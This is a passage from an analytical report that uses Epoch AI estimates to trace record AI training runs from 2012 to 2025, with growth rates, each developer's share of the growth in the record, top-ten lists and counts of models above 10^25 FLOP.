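If FLAN used about as much compute as LaMDA, it drops off the list and two other models join it. Megatron-Turing NLG would take the record in October 2021. ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which the Chinese search company Baidu trained with the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, would take it that December with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and keep it until April 2022. A Chinese firm would then have had the largest known run for a little over three months, two years before most discussion of Chinese competition at the frontier.

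Google's next two entries are PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, and Minerva, which is PaLM with further training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva's total of 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore counts PaLM's training, about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a second time. If the two are treated as one run, the next model is probably GPT-3.5, at 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, in November 2022.

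### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, 2023 to 2025

GPT-4 used 7.8 times as much compute as Minerva, the largest increase on the list. GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster successor, is on the list only because its compute estimate is about 5% higher than GPT-4's, which is well within the uncertainty of both estimates. Google DeepMind first set the record in December 2023 with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used a little over twice as much compute as GPT-4.

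The record then stood for 14 months, until xAI, a company less than two years old, trained Grok 3 with seven times as much compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 followed ten days later at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any model before Grok 3. xAI broke its own record with Grok 4 in July 2025.

The estimates since 2023 are less certain, but the order of the main steps is fairly safe because GPT-4 and Grok 3 each used at least seven times as much training compute as the previous record holder.

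### How fast the largest runs grew

Between the Toronto run of June 2012 and Grok 4, the training compute record grew by a factor of 1.9 billion, or about 5.1-fold a year. Growth averaged about tenfold a year up to GNMT in September 2016 and 3.6-fold a year from then to Grok 4. GNMT's compute is uncertain, but growth slowed at both ends of the estimated range. The two rates are 8-fold and 4.1-fold with the lowest estimate, and nearly 14-fold and 3.1-fold with the highest.

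Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting trend lines to record-setting models, because a few unusually expensive projects can dominate the result. A trend across many large models is more reliable, and it shows a similar slowdown. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that the training compute of models among the ten largest at release grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but a line with a bend fits the data much better than a straight one. Growth was 4.2-fold a year after the bend, which Epoch AI places around 2018 and probably between October 2016 and August 2019.

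AlphaGo Zero affects this result too. When Epoch AI put the two AlphaGo systems back in at their old figures, the growth rate since 2018 fell to 3.3-fold. Lyzhov concluded in 2021 that growth had nearly stalled after 2018, with compute taking more than two years to double, but he started from the AlphaGo Zero figure that included its games. On the current figure, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and the stall disappears. A milder slowdown remains even when AlphaGo Zero is left out.

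The slowdown can also be described as a jump between two periods of similar growth. Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that the record had doubled about every seven months both before and after 2015, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Between the two periods, it rose suddenly from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's current table has several runs inside that gap, including Seq2Seq, SNM-skip and AlphaGo Fan. With those runs included, the jump looks more like two years of very fast growth, which is closer to the 2024 account.

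Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that growth slowed because early researchers had been using far less computing power than they could have bought. They could scale up quickly by using more of the existing hardware, until runs of around 10²² FLOP began to need large purpose-built clusters. OpenAI's description of the early years supports this. Between 2012 and 2014 most teams used one to eight graphics cards, because software for training on many at once was uncommon. From 2014 to 2016 the largest projects used 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Better methods for splitting up the work then raised that limit. In 2018 OpenAI believed the hardware for the largest runs still cost only a few million dollars to buy. The date of the slowdown depends on which models are included.

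Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a large training run has risen about 1.7-fold a year, the length of the run 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Together these imply that training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measures directly, because the data for each factor come from different sets of models. The increase in the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth.

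The training compute of the leading companies' largest models grew at roughly the same pace. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 5.3-fold a year at OpenAI, 4.9-fold at Google (including DeepMind) and 7.1-fold at Meta. The margins of error overlap, and the three companies' data start in different years.

Epoch AI recommends summarizing the growth in training compute as four to five times a year. It checked this figure by projecting forward from GPT-3 at fourfold a year. The projection gave 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the date of GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ for the date of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compared with estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ for the models themselves. The same projection gives 3.7 × 10²⁶ for July 2025, compared with 5.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. Epoch AI's later fit to 428 notable models up to September 2025 gives growth of 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2.

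### Runs since Grok 4

Grok 4 has the largest published training compute estimate in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI still names it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in a summary of its databases that links to polling results from July 2026.

GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-4.5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 did. Epoch AI explained why in a September 2025 article, listed in its *AI software progress*, and expected that GPT-6 probably would not do the same. A leading developer can therefore release a new top model without setting a new record for training compute.

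If the record had grown by a factor of four to five a year, it would have reached roughly 3.5 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, seven to ten times Grok 4's figure. A developer may have trained a model of that size without publishing enough for anyone to estimate its compute, or nobody may have trained one. Seventeen months without a new record is long, but the record also stood for 17 months after DistBelief NNLM in 2013 and for 19 months after GNMT.

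## How much of the growth came from each group?

Google, not counting DeepMind, produced about 40% of the growth in the training compute record between June 2012 and July 2025. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic together produced 27%, with 14 points from OpenAI, 13 from DeepMind and none from Anthropic. OpenAI produced none of the growth before GPT-3 in May 2020, but it has produced 37% of the growth since then, more than any other developer. These percentages measure growth in powers of ten, and some of them depend heavily on one or two doubtful estimates.

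### Counting in powers of ten

Each record run's contribution to growth is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of its training compute to the previous record. This is the number of powers of ten the run added, so a tenfold increase counts as 1, a hundredfold increase as 2, and a doubling as 0.30. A developer's share of the growth is the total for its own record runs divided by the total for all record runs.

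growth share = sum of log₁₀(new record ÷ old record) over the developer's runs ÷ the same sum over all runs

For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 7.8 times the previous record of 2.7 × 10²⁴, set by Minerva. That is an increase of 0.89 powers of ten. Over the whole period the record rose from 5.4 × 10¹⁶ to 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 9.97 powers of ten, so GPT-4 alone accounts for 8.9% of the growth.

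Measuring growth in powers of ten means that a tenfold increase counts the same in 2014 as in 2024. Counting the FLOP that each run added would be simpler, but it would give almost all the credit to the developers that set the latest records. xAI's two Grok models would account for 90% of the growth since 2012, Google DeepMind for 6%, OpenAI for 4%, and all other developers together for about 0.5%. The shares would also change greatly with each large run. Just before Grok 3, the same method would have given Google DeepMind 56% and OpenAI 39%.

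### The shares

The table applies the method to the 24 record runs in Epoch AI's data.

| Developer | Record runs | Powers of ten added | Share, 2012 to 2025 | Share before GPT-3 | Share from GPT-3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google outside DeepMind | 9 | 3.96 | 39.7% | 49% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 1.36 | 13.7% | 0% | 37% |
| DeepMind | 3 | 1.32 | 13.3% | 21% | 0% |
| Universities | 2 | 1.25 | 12.5% | 20% | 0% |
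| xAI | 2 | 1.00 | 10.0% | 0% | 27% |
| Nvidia | 1 | 0.40 | 4.0% | 6% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0.36 | 3.6% | 0% | 10% |
| Facebook | 1 | 0.12 | 1.2% | 2% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0.12 | 1.2% | 2% | 0% |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 0.08 | 0.8% | 0% | 2% |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chinese firms | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The record rose by 6.3 powers of ten before GPT-3 and by 3.7 from GPT-3 on, so the earlier period counts for more in the overall shares. This is why Google is so far ahead. Much of its credit comes from models that few people remember, such as SNM-skip, which added more than any run in the table except GPT-4, Grok 3 and FLAN. Together, SNM-skip and those three runs produced a third of all the growth.

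The eight records that beat the previous one by less than 50% together added 0.72 powers of ten, or 7% of the total. Several of them are probably wrong, but that wouldn't change the overall result much.

### How errors move credit around

Every record except the last enters the sum twice, first as the new record and then as the baseline for the next one. If its compute estimate is too high, its developer gets too much credit and the next record holder gets too little by the same amount. The error doesn't change the total, which depends only on the first and last figures.

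Sevilla and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in each estimate when they calculated their trends. A twofold error in one record moves 0.30 powers of ten, or 3 percentage points of growth share, from one developer to the next. A threefold error, the limit for a Confident estimate, moves nearly 5 points. Larger errors can also change which runs were records.

An error in a record model's compute doesn't change its developer's share if the same developer also set the next record. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch AI's data from early 2025, lists Grok 3 at 4.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third more than the current figure. xAI's share is 10% with either number, because xAI also set the next record and its total covers the growth from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Grok 4. The sevenfold disagreement about Seq2Seq's compute makes no difference either. With OpenAI's lower estimates, Seq2Seq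 drops off the list, and Google gets the same credit three months later for SNM-skip.

The estimates that matter are therefore the ones where the record passed from one developer to another. The next table shows how the shares change when some of these estimates change, or when the count starts or stops at a different date. "Three labs" excludes Google DeepMind, and the last column adds it.

| Change | Google outside DeepMind | OpenAI | DeepMind | Three labs | Three labs and Google DeepMind |
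|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 14% | 13% | 27% | 31% |
| AlphaGo Zero at 1.4 × 10²³ | 38% | 13% | 21% | 34% | 38% |
| AlphaGo Zero at 3.2 × 10²³ | 38% | 9% | 25% | 34% | 38% |
| FLAN left out | 35% | 14% | 13% | 27% | 31% |
| GNMT at its lowest | 35% | 14% | 13% | 27% | 31% |
| GNMT at its highest | 45% | 14% | 13% | 27% | 31% |
| GPT-4 at its lowest | 40% | 9% | 13% | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-4 at its highest | 40% | 17% | 13% | 30% | 31% |
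| Start in May 2010 | 33% | 11% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| Start in January 2016 | 26% | 22% | 20% | 42% | 48% |
| Stop at the end of 2024 | 44% | 15% | 15% | 30% | 34% |

### Changing the estimates

The three labs' share of the growth depends most on AlphaGo Zero, which sets a record only if its compute includes the games it played against itself. At the 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP implied by OpenAI's 2018 analysis, it used 21 times as much compute as GNMT and adds 1.33 powers of ten. Including it raises DeepMind's share from 13% to 21%, even though AlphaStar then no longer sets a record.

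At that figure, GPT-3 is still a record by a factor of 2.2. A direct count of the games gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP instead, in which case GPT-3 is not a record and OpenAI's share falls to 9%. The three labs' total is 34% either way, because the choice of figure mostly shifts credit between DeepMind and OpenAI.

Google's share depends on how much compute FLAN used. If FLAN used only about as much as the closely related LaMDA, Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia sets the next record, raising it by 0.37 powers of ten, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan then raises it by another 0.07. Google regains the record with PaLM, but its overall share drops to 35%. Its share since GPT-3 falls from 24% to 12%, while Microsoft and Nvidia together get 10% and Baidu gets 2%. This is the only one of the tests in which a Chinese firm accounts for any of the growth.

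The estimate of GNMT's training compute has an even larger effect on Google's overall share. If GNMT used 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, the low end of its range, Google's automated search for network designs slightly exceeded it about six weeks later, at 2.2 × 10²¹. Most of the growth credited to GNMT then goes to Facebook, whose share rises from 1% to 6%. If GNMT used 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, the high end, Facebook gets no credit, Nvidia's record is only 5% above GNMT, and Google's share is 45%.

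*Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. At the top of that range, OpenAI accounts for 17% of the growth, and Google DeepMind's share falls to less than 1% because Gemini 1.0 Ultra used only slightly more compute than GPT-4. At the bottom, assuming GPT-4 Turbo was no larger than GPT-4, OpenAI accounts for 9% and Google DeepMind for 7%. In that case, the start-up Inflection AI also briefly holds the record with Inflection-2, which came out two weeks before Gemini.

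### Changing the dates

Sevilla and colleagues found that their growth rate hardly changes if they start in 2012 instead of 2010, with doubling times of 5.7 and 5.6 months. Each group's share of the growth depends more on the starting point. The first model in Epoch AI's table, from the University of Montreal in May 2010, used 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. By September a Johns Hopkins model had used 150 times as much. If the count begins with the Montreal model, universities account for 28% of the growth instead of 12.5%, and every company's share falls. Part of that jump may be an artefact, because the table leaves out everything before 2010, and including a larger run from an earlier year would reduce it.

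The three labs' share of the growth is larger if the count starts later. OpenAI launched in December 2015, so a count from January 2016 covers only the years when both it and DeepMind were active. Over that period, the three labs account for 42% of the growth, or 48% if Google DeepMind is included. Google outside DeepMind still has the largest share of any single developer, at 26%, followed by OpenAI at 22%. The later start excludes both university records and all the early Google records except GNMT.

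The shares since GPT-3 are the least stable, because they are based on only ten records. OpenAI's 37% includes the credit for GPT-3. If the count starts just after GPT-3, OpenAI falls to 28% and xAI leads with 31%. If it starts with GPT-3 and stops at the end of 2024, before xAI's first record, OpenAI has 51%.

### Changing the groups

Google DeepMind set only one record, so counting its models with the three labs rather than with Google changes the overall result little. The three labs account for 27% of the growth without Google DeepMind and 31% with it. The choice makes more difference for growth since GPT-3, where the figures are 37% and 47%.

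xAI's place matters more. A reader who accepts Elon Musk's account of xAI as a safer kind of AI company would add its 10% to the total. With Google DeepMind as well, the safety-motivated group would then have 41% of the growth since 2012 and 74% of the growth since GPT-3.

Counting by owner gives nearly the opposite result. When Epoch AI calculated growth rates for each company in 2024, it counted all of Google's models under Google DeepMind, including those from Google Brain and from DeepMind before the merger. Grouped this way, Google accounts for 57% of the growth since 2012, and OpenAI, with 14%, is the only one of the three labs credited separately with any growth.

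### Two close records

Epoch AI's confidence grades help estimate how likely it is that a record was real. Two records deserve a closer look because the runner-up belonged to a different group.

The first comparison is between DeepMind's AlphaStar and Google Brain's Meena. Epoch AI estimates 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP for both, so each is equally likely to have been the larger, however uncertain the estimates are. DeepMind gets the credit because it published three months earlier. If AlphaStar's true figure was below that of T5, the previous record holder, all of its credit would go to Meena. DeepMind's share would then fall to 8%, Google's would rise to 45%, and the three labs would have 22%.

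*"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Alex Lyzhov, 2021) gives the higher figure of 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaStar. On that estimate, there is about a three in four chance that AlphaStar was the larger of the two, if both figures deserve the Confident grade. DeepMind's share would then be 16% and OpenAI's 11%, because GPT-3 would have raised the record by less. The total for the three labs would stay at 27%.

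The second is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, estimated at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Both estimates have the lowest grade, Speculative. According to Epoch AI's notes, the Gemini figure is based on limited evidence and combines test scores with "guesstimates" about the hardware. Based on the grades alone, the chance that Gemini used more compute is only about 62%. GPT-4 also has its own interval, which spans about a factor of five, while the range implied by its grade spans nearly a factor of a thousand. Using the narrower interval raises the chance to 66%.

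If Gemini was smaller than GPT-4 Turbo, Google DeepMind set no record. The next record would be OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's share would rise to 16% and xAI's to 11%.

Anthropic's zero is also less certain in this case. *Compute-intensive models* puts the training compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released five weeks after GPT-4o, only 4% below GPT-4o's, and both estimates are based on test scores. Epoch AI later lowered its figure for Claude to 2.7 × 10²⁵. Anthropic probably didn't set a record in 2024, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule that out.

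### Which results hold up

Google outside DeepMind has the largest share since 2012 in every test that changes one estimate or one date. It loses first place only when several unfavorable changes are combined. For example, using the lowest estimate for GNMT, excluding FLAN and counting AlphaGo Zero at 3.2 × 10²³ gives DeepMind 30% and the rest of Google 29%. Each of these changes is plausible, but all three together are unlikely.

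The three labs' share also stays below half in all of these tests, at 22% to 42%, or 25% to 48% with Google DeepMind. It passes half only when two changes are combined. With a start in 2016 and AlphaGo Zero at 1.4 × 10²³, the three labs have 54% of the growth without Google DeepMind. Someone who thinks that the games should count and that the years before OpenAI existed should not can reasonably conclude that the three labs produced most of the growth.

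OpenAI's lead since GPT-3 disappears if the count starts just after GPT-3, if AlphaGo Zero was the larger run, or if GPT-4's training compute was at the bottom of its estimated range. In each case, OpenAI's share has still been much larger since 2020 than before, when it was zero.

### Problems with the measure

A growth share shows which developers set the records, not how much lower the record would have been without them. Without OpenAI's runs, the record at the end of 2023 would still be 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because Google DeepMind had trained Gemini. Removing xAI's Grok models would lower the final record to GPT-4.5's 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while removing any other developer's models would leave it unchanged. These comparisons assume that the remaining developers would have trained the same models, which may not be true because developers respond to one another.

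Measuring growth in powers of ten also gives a lot of weight to early runs that used little compute. The Toronto dropout model, which took one graphics card four days, added 0.70 powers of ten, while Gemini 1.0 Ultra, trained on an estimated 57,000 of Google's chips, added 0.36. A measure that gives more weight to recent years would be better for studying spending or electricity use, but counting raw FLOP gives them too much.

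A single unusually large run can distort the shares for years. It is credited with growth that other developers might soon have produced anyway, and the next few developers get no credit. AlphaGo Zero, for example, would leave four models that otherwise set records with no credit. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI prefers to measure growth rates across the ten largest models. The exact number makes little difference, since growth is between 5.2-fold and 5.4-fold a year for any choice from the top five to the top 20.

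Runs that come close to the record get no credit, although there are many of them. For the years to 2028, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a median of 14 to 16 models within a factor of ten of the largest run. The result can also be arbitrary because it depends on the order of releases. GPT-4.5 adds nothing to OpenAI's share because OpenAI released it ten days after Grok 3. If the order had been reversed, OpenAI would have 20% of the growth since 2012 and xAI 4%, or 54% and 10% of the growth since GPT-3.

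## Who else came close to the largest runs?

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic together had three of the ten largest known models on all three dates counted: the end of 2020, the end of 2022 and September 2025. Google outside DeepMind had five on each of the first two dates but none in September 2025, when xAI had three and Meta had two.

### The ten largest models on three dates

These lists use Epoch AI's table of notable models, which ends in September 2025. Training compute in FLOP follows each name.

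| Rank | End of 2020 | End of 2022 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-3 (OpenAI), 3.1 × 10²³ | Minerva (Google), 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4 (xAI), 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | AlphaStar (DeepMind), 1.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI), 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Grok 3 (xAI), 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | Meena (Google), 1.1 × 10²³ | PaLM (Google), 2.5 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI), 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | mT5-XXL (Google), 8.2 × 10²² | U-PaLM (Google), 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Llama 4 Behemoth preview (Meta), 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
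| 5 | OpenAI Five (OpenAI), 6.7 × 10²² | Flan-PaLM (Google), 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind), 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | GShard (Google), 4.8 × 10²² | FLAN (Google), 2.0 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4o (OpenAI), 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 | T5-11B (Google), 3.3 × 10²² | ERNIE 3.0 Titan (Baidu), 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 | Noisy Student (Google and Carnegie Mellon), 2.6 × 10²² | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia), 8.6 × 10²³ | GLM-4-Plus (Z.ai), 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
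| 9 | Megatron-BERT (Nvidia), 2.2 × 10²² | Gopher (DeepMind), 6.3 × 10²³ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic), 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | XLM-RoBERTa (Facebook), 2.1 × 10²² | Chinchilla (DeepMind), 5.8 × 10²³ | Grok-2 (xAI), 3.0 × 10²⁵ |

Grouped by developer, the places are:

| Group | End of 2020 | End of 2022 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three labs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | – | – | 1 |
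| Google outside DeepMind | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| xAI | – | – | 3 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese firms | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 2020 list depends on whether AlphaGo Zero's compute total includes the games it played against itself. If it does, AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master both pass 10²³ FLOP and replace Megatron-BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. The three labs would then have five places, and Google would have the other five.

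Google's five places at the end of 2022 overstate how many large runs it had done, because Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM are all PaLM with further training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts a model and its further-trained versions once, because its goal is to count distinct training runs. By that rule, Google has three places, for PaLM, FLAN and the image generator Parti. Meta's OPT-175B joins the list, and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 ties for tenth with BLOOM, a model from the company Hugging Face and the BigScience research project. The three labs still have three places.

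The 2025 list is much less certain in its lower half. The models from sixth to twelfth place are all within a factor of about 1.5 of one another, which is less than the error in most of the estimates. Some entries are doubtful for other reasons:

- Meta had not finished training Llama 4 Behemoth when it previewed the model in April 2025, so the figure for it is preliminary.
- Epoch AI estimated GLM-4-Plus from its test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known training compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It overestimated all three of the Chinese models in that test, by 1.1 times for Qwen-2, 1.9 times for Qwen-2.5 and 4.6 times for DeepSeek-V2.
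- The table has no figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, both from May 2025. A broader list by Epoch AI puts them at 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with the lowest confidence grade.

Removing the first two models and adding the two Claude models gives the three labs five places, or six with Google DeepMind. Errors in the estimates could also lower the three labs' count. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI estimates that training used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the estimates for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor are somewhat too high, ByteDance's Doubao-pro takes the last place and the three labs have two.

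### How many models came within a factor of ten

Another measure of closeness is the number of models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the record holder. In Epoch AI's table there were 7 at the end of 2020, 24 at the end of 2022 and 27 at the end of 2024. Those 27 came from about 15 developers, including Amazon, China Telecom and the start-up Reka AI. By September 2025 there were only five: two from xAI and one each from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Gemini 1.0 Ultra only just qualifies, at exactly a tenth of Grok 4's compute on rounded figures.

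These counts include further-trained versions of models. Epoch AI's own count excludes them and covers one year at a time, with a median of three models a year since 2010.

The group near the record shrank in 2025 mostly because xAI set two new records, which raised the record tenfold in five months. Missing data accounts for some of the drop. Several of the most likely candidates, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate in the table, so the group was probably larger than five.

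### Models above 10²⁵ FLOP

A fixed threshold stays the same when one developer trains a much larger model. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to pass this threshold, in March 2023. By September 2025, the table of notable models included 23 above it, from 13 developers.

The last column below counts models in Epoch AI's broader list from around mid-2025, which also includes models that Epoch AI believes passed the threshold but has no figure for.

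| Developer | Notable models up to September 2025, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP | Number | Broader list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (21), GPT-4o (3.8), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2), GPT-4 (2.1) | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.3), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2.7), Claude 3 Opus (1.6) | 3 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6) | 2 | 6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 (50), Grok 3 (35), Grok-2 (3.0) | 3 | 2 |
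| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2), Llama 3.1 405B (3.8) | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese firms | GLM-4-Plus (3.6), Doubao-pro (2.5), Qwen3-Max (1.5), Pangu Ultra (1.1) | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 (2.1), Mistral Large (1.1) | 2 | 2 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B (1.8) | 1 | 1 |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 (1.0) | 1 | 2 |
| Saudi Aramco | Metabrain (1.0) | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 23 | 33 |

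The three labs trained 7 of the 23 models (30%), or 9 if Google DeepMind is included. In the broader list, they trained 13 of 33, or 19 with Google DeepMind, which is more than half. Ten of the 12 models that appear only in the broader list are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Of the eight models with no compute figure, four are from OpenAI and four are from Google DeepMind.

Epoch AI included several models on the broader list partly because their developers had enough chips to train at that scale. For example, it added OpenAI's video generator Sora because Sora outperformed a Meta model trained with somewhat less than 10²⁵ FLOP and because OpenAI had many chips. This is a reasonable guess about Sora, but it assumes that companies with many chips use them on large runs. The list also counts OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, although both were probably built on a model like GPT-4o.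 Without those two, the three labs and Google DeepMind have 17 of the remaining 31 models.

The two sources also give different figures for individual models. The broader list has GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the figure in the table of notable models. With either figure, GPT-4.5 used more training compute than any model published before Grok 3, and OpenAI remains third in September 2025 if the Claude 4 models are left out.

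### Claude models in 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. By Kaplan's account, most of the 2026 models used less than a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, which came out the year before.

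The total includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks after its main training, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, used more. Anthropic may therefore have approached or even passed the record with one or two models in 2026, while most of its releases were well below it.

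Kaplan's statement is also relevant to forecasts. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of about 10 to 80. By September 2025 its table listed three. If other leading developers also trained most of their 2026 models below 10²⁶ FLOP, the total is likely to be towards the bottom of that range. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Kaplan's statement casts less doubt on that forecast, because a model can use far less compute than the largest run and still count.

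### Growth at each company

The training compute of the largest models at OpenAI, Google and Meta grew at broadly similar rates, but Epoch AI's 2024 estimates of those rates have wide intervals. For each company, Epoch AI used only models that were among the company's ten largest when released.

| Company | Growth in training compute per year | 90% interval | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5-fold | 3 to 10 | August 2017 to May 2024 |
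| Google, including DeepMind | 5-fold | 4 to 6 | July 2012 to May 2024 |
| Meta | 7-fold | 5 to 10 | July 2015 to May 2024 |

The intervals overlap too much to show that Meta's largest models gained on OpenAI's, though the central estimates imply a gain of about 40% a year. Epoch AI also found no decisive evidence that Gemini 1.0 Ultra marked a faster pace at Google.

xAI, which Epoch AI did not include, grew much faster. Its first model, Grok-1, used 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2023, and Grok 4 used about 170 times as much 20 months later, which is a rate of about 21-fold a year. A new company can grow this quickly because it starts far behind. Grok-1 used about an eighth as much compute as the largest model of its time, and the rate says little about how fast xAI could continue.

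### Meta

Meta has come close to the record once since 2018, with Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Published | FLOP | Share of the record at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 17% |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 20% |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 4% |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 76% |
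| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | April 2025 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 15% |

According to Rahman and colleagues, OPT-175B was the first model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that anyone could download. Meta released it two years after GPT-3 and made it about as large. For the next year, Meta increased its training compute slowly while OpenAI moved to GPT-4. Meta then increased the compute of its largest run 47-fold in the year between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

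Llama 3.1 405B is also one of the better-documented models near the record. Epoch AI could calculate its training compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, but estimated GPT-4o's, which is almost the same, from test scores. Meta may therefore have trained the largest model of mid-2024 apart from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but the difference between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o is too small to measure.

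Meta previewed Behemoth seven weeks after Grok 3 came out. Had it done so before Grok 3, Behemoth would have set a nominal record for training compute, about 4% above Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The two Llama 4 models that Meta released on the day of the preview used much less compute: 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Scout and 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Maverick. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model, and that it planned to keep its next model, code-named Avocado, closed at first.

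### Microsoft

Microsoft's largest runs came before it became known for AI products. Its language model Turing-NLG, from February 2020, used 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventh of the record, and was the twelfth-largest model at the end of 2020. In October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia published Megatron-Turing NLG, which used 54 times as much compute. This was 43% of the compute listed for FLAN, the record holder, though FLAN's figure looks too high.

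No model that Microsoft has trained since appears near the top of Epoch AI's table. The largest is LLaVA, an image-and-text model from April 2023 that Microsoft made with the University of Wisconsin and Columbia University. LLaVA used 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/270 as much as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. Epoch AI also searched exhaustively through the recent releases of seven companies, including Microsoft, for models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none from Microsoft.

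Microsoft's products gave little sign of this. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbots on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, ran on Microsoft's own models or on GPT-4. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer at the time, so it could sell a model from a record-size training run without doing such a run itself.

### Chinese firms

Chinese developers came closest to the record in late 2021 and again in the second half of 2024.

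| Model | Developer | Published | FLOP | Share of the record at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 17% |
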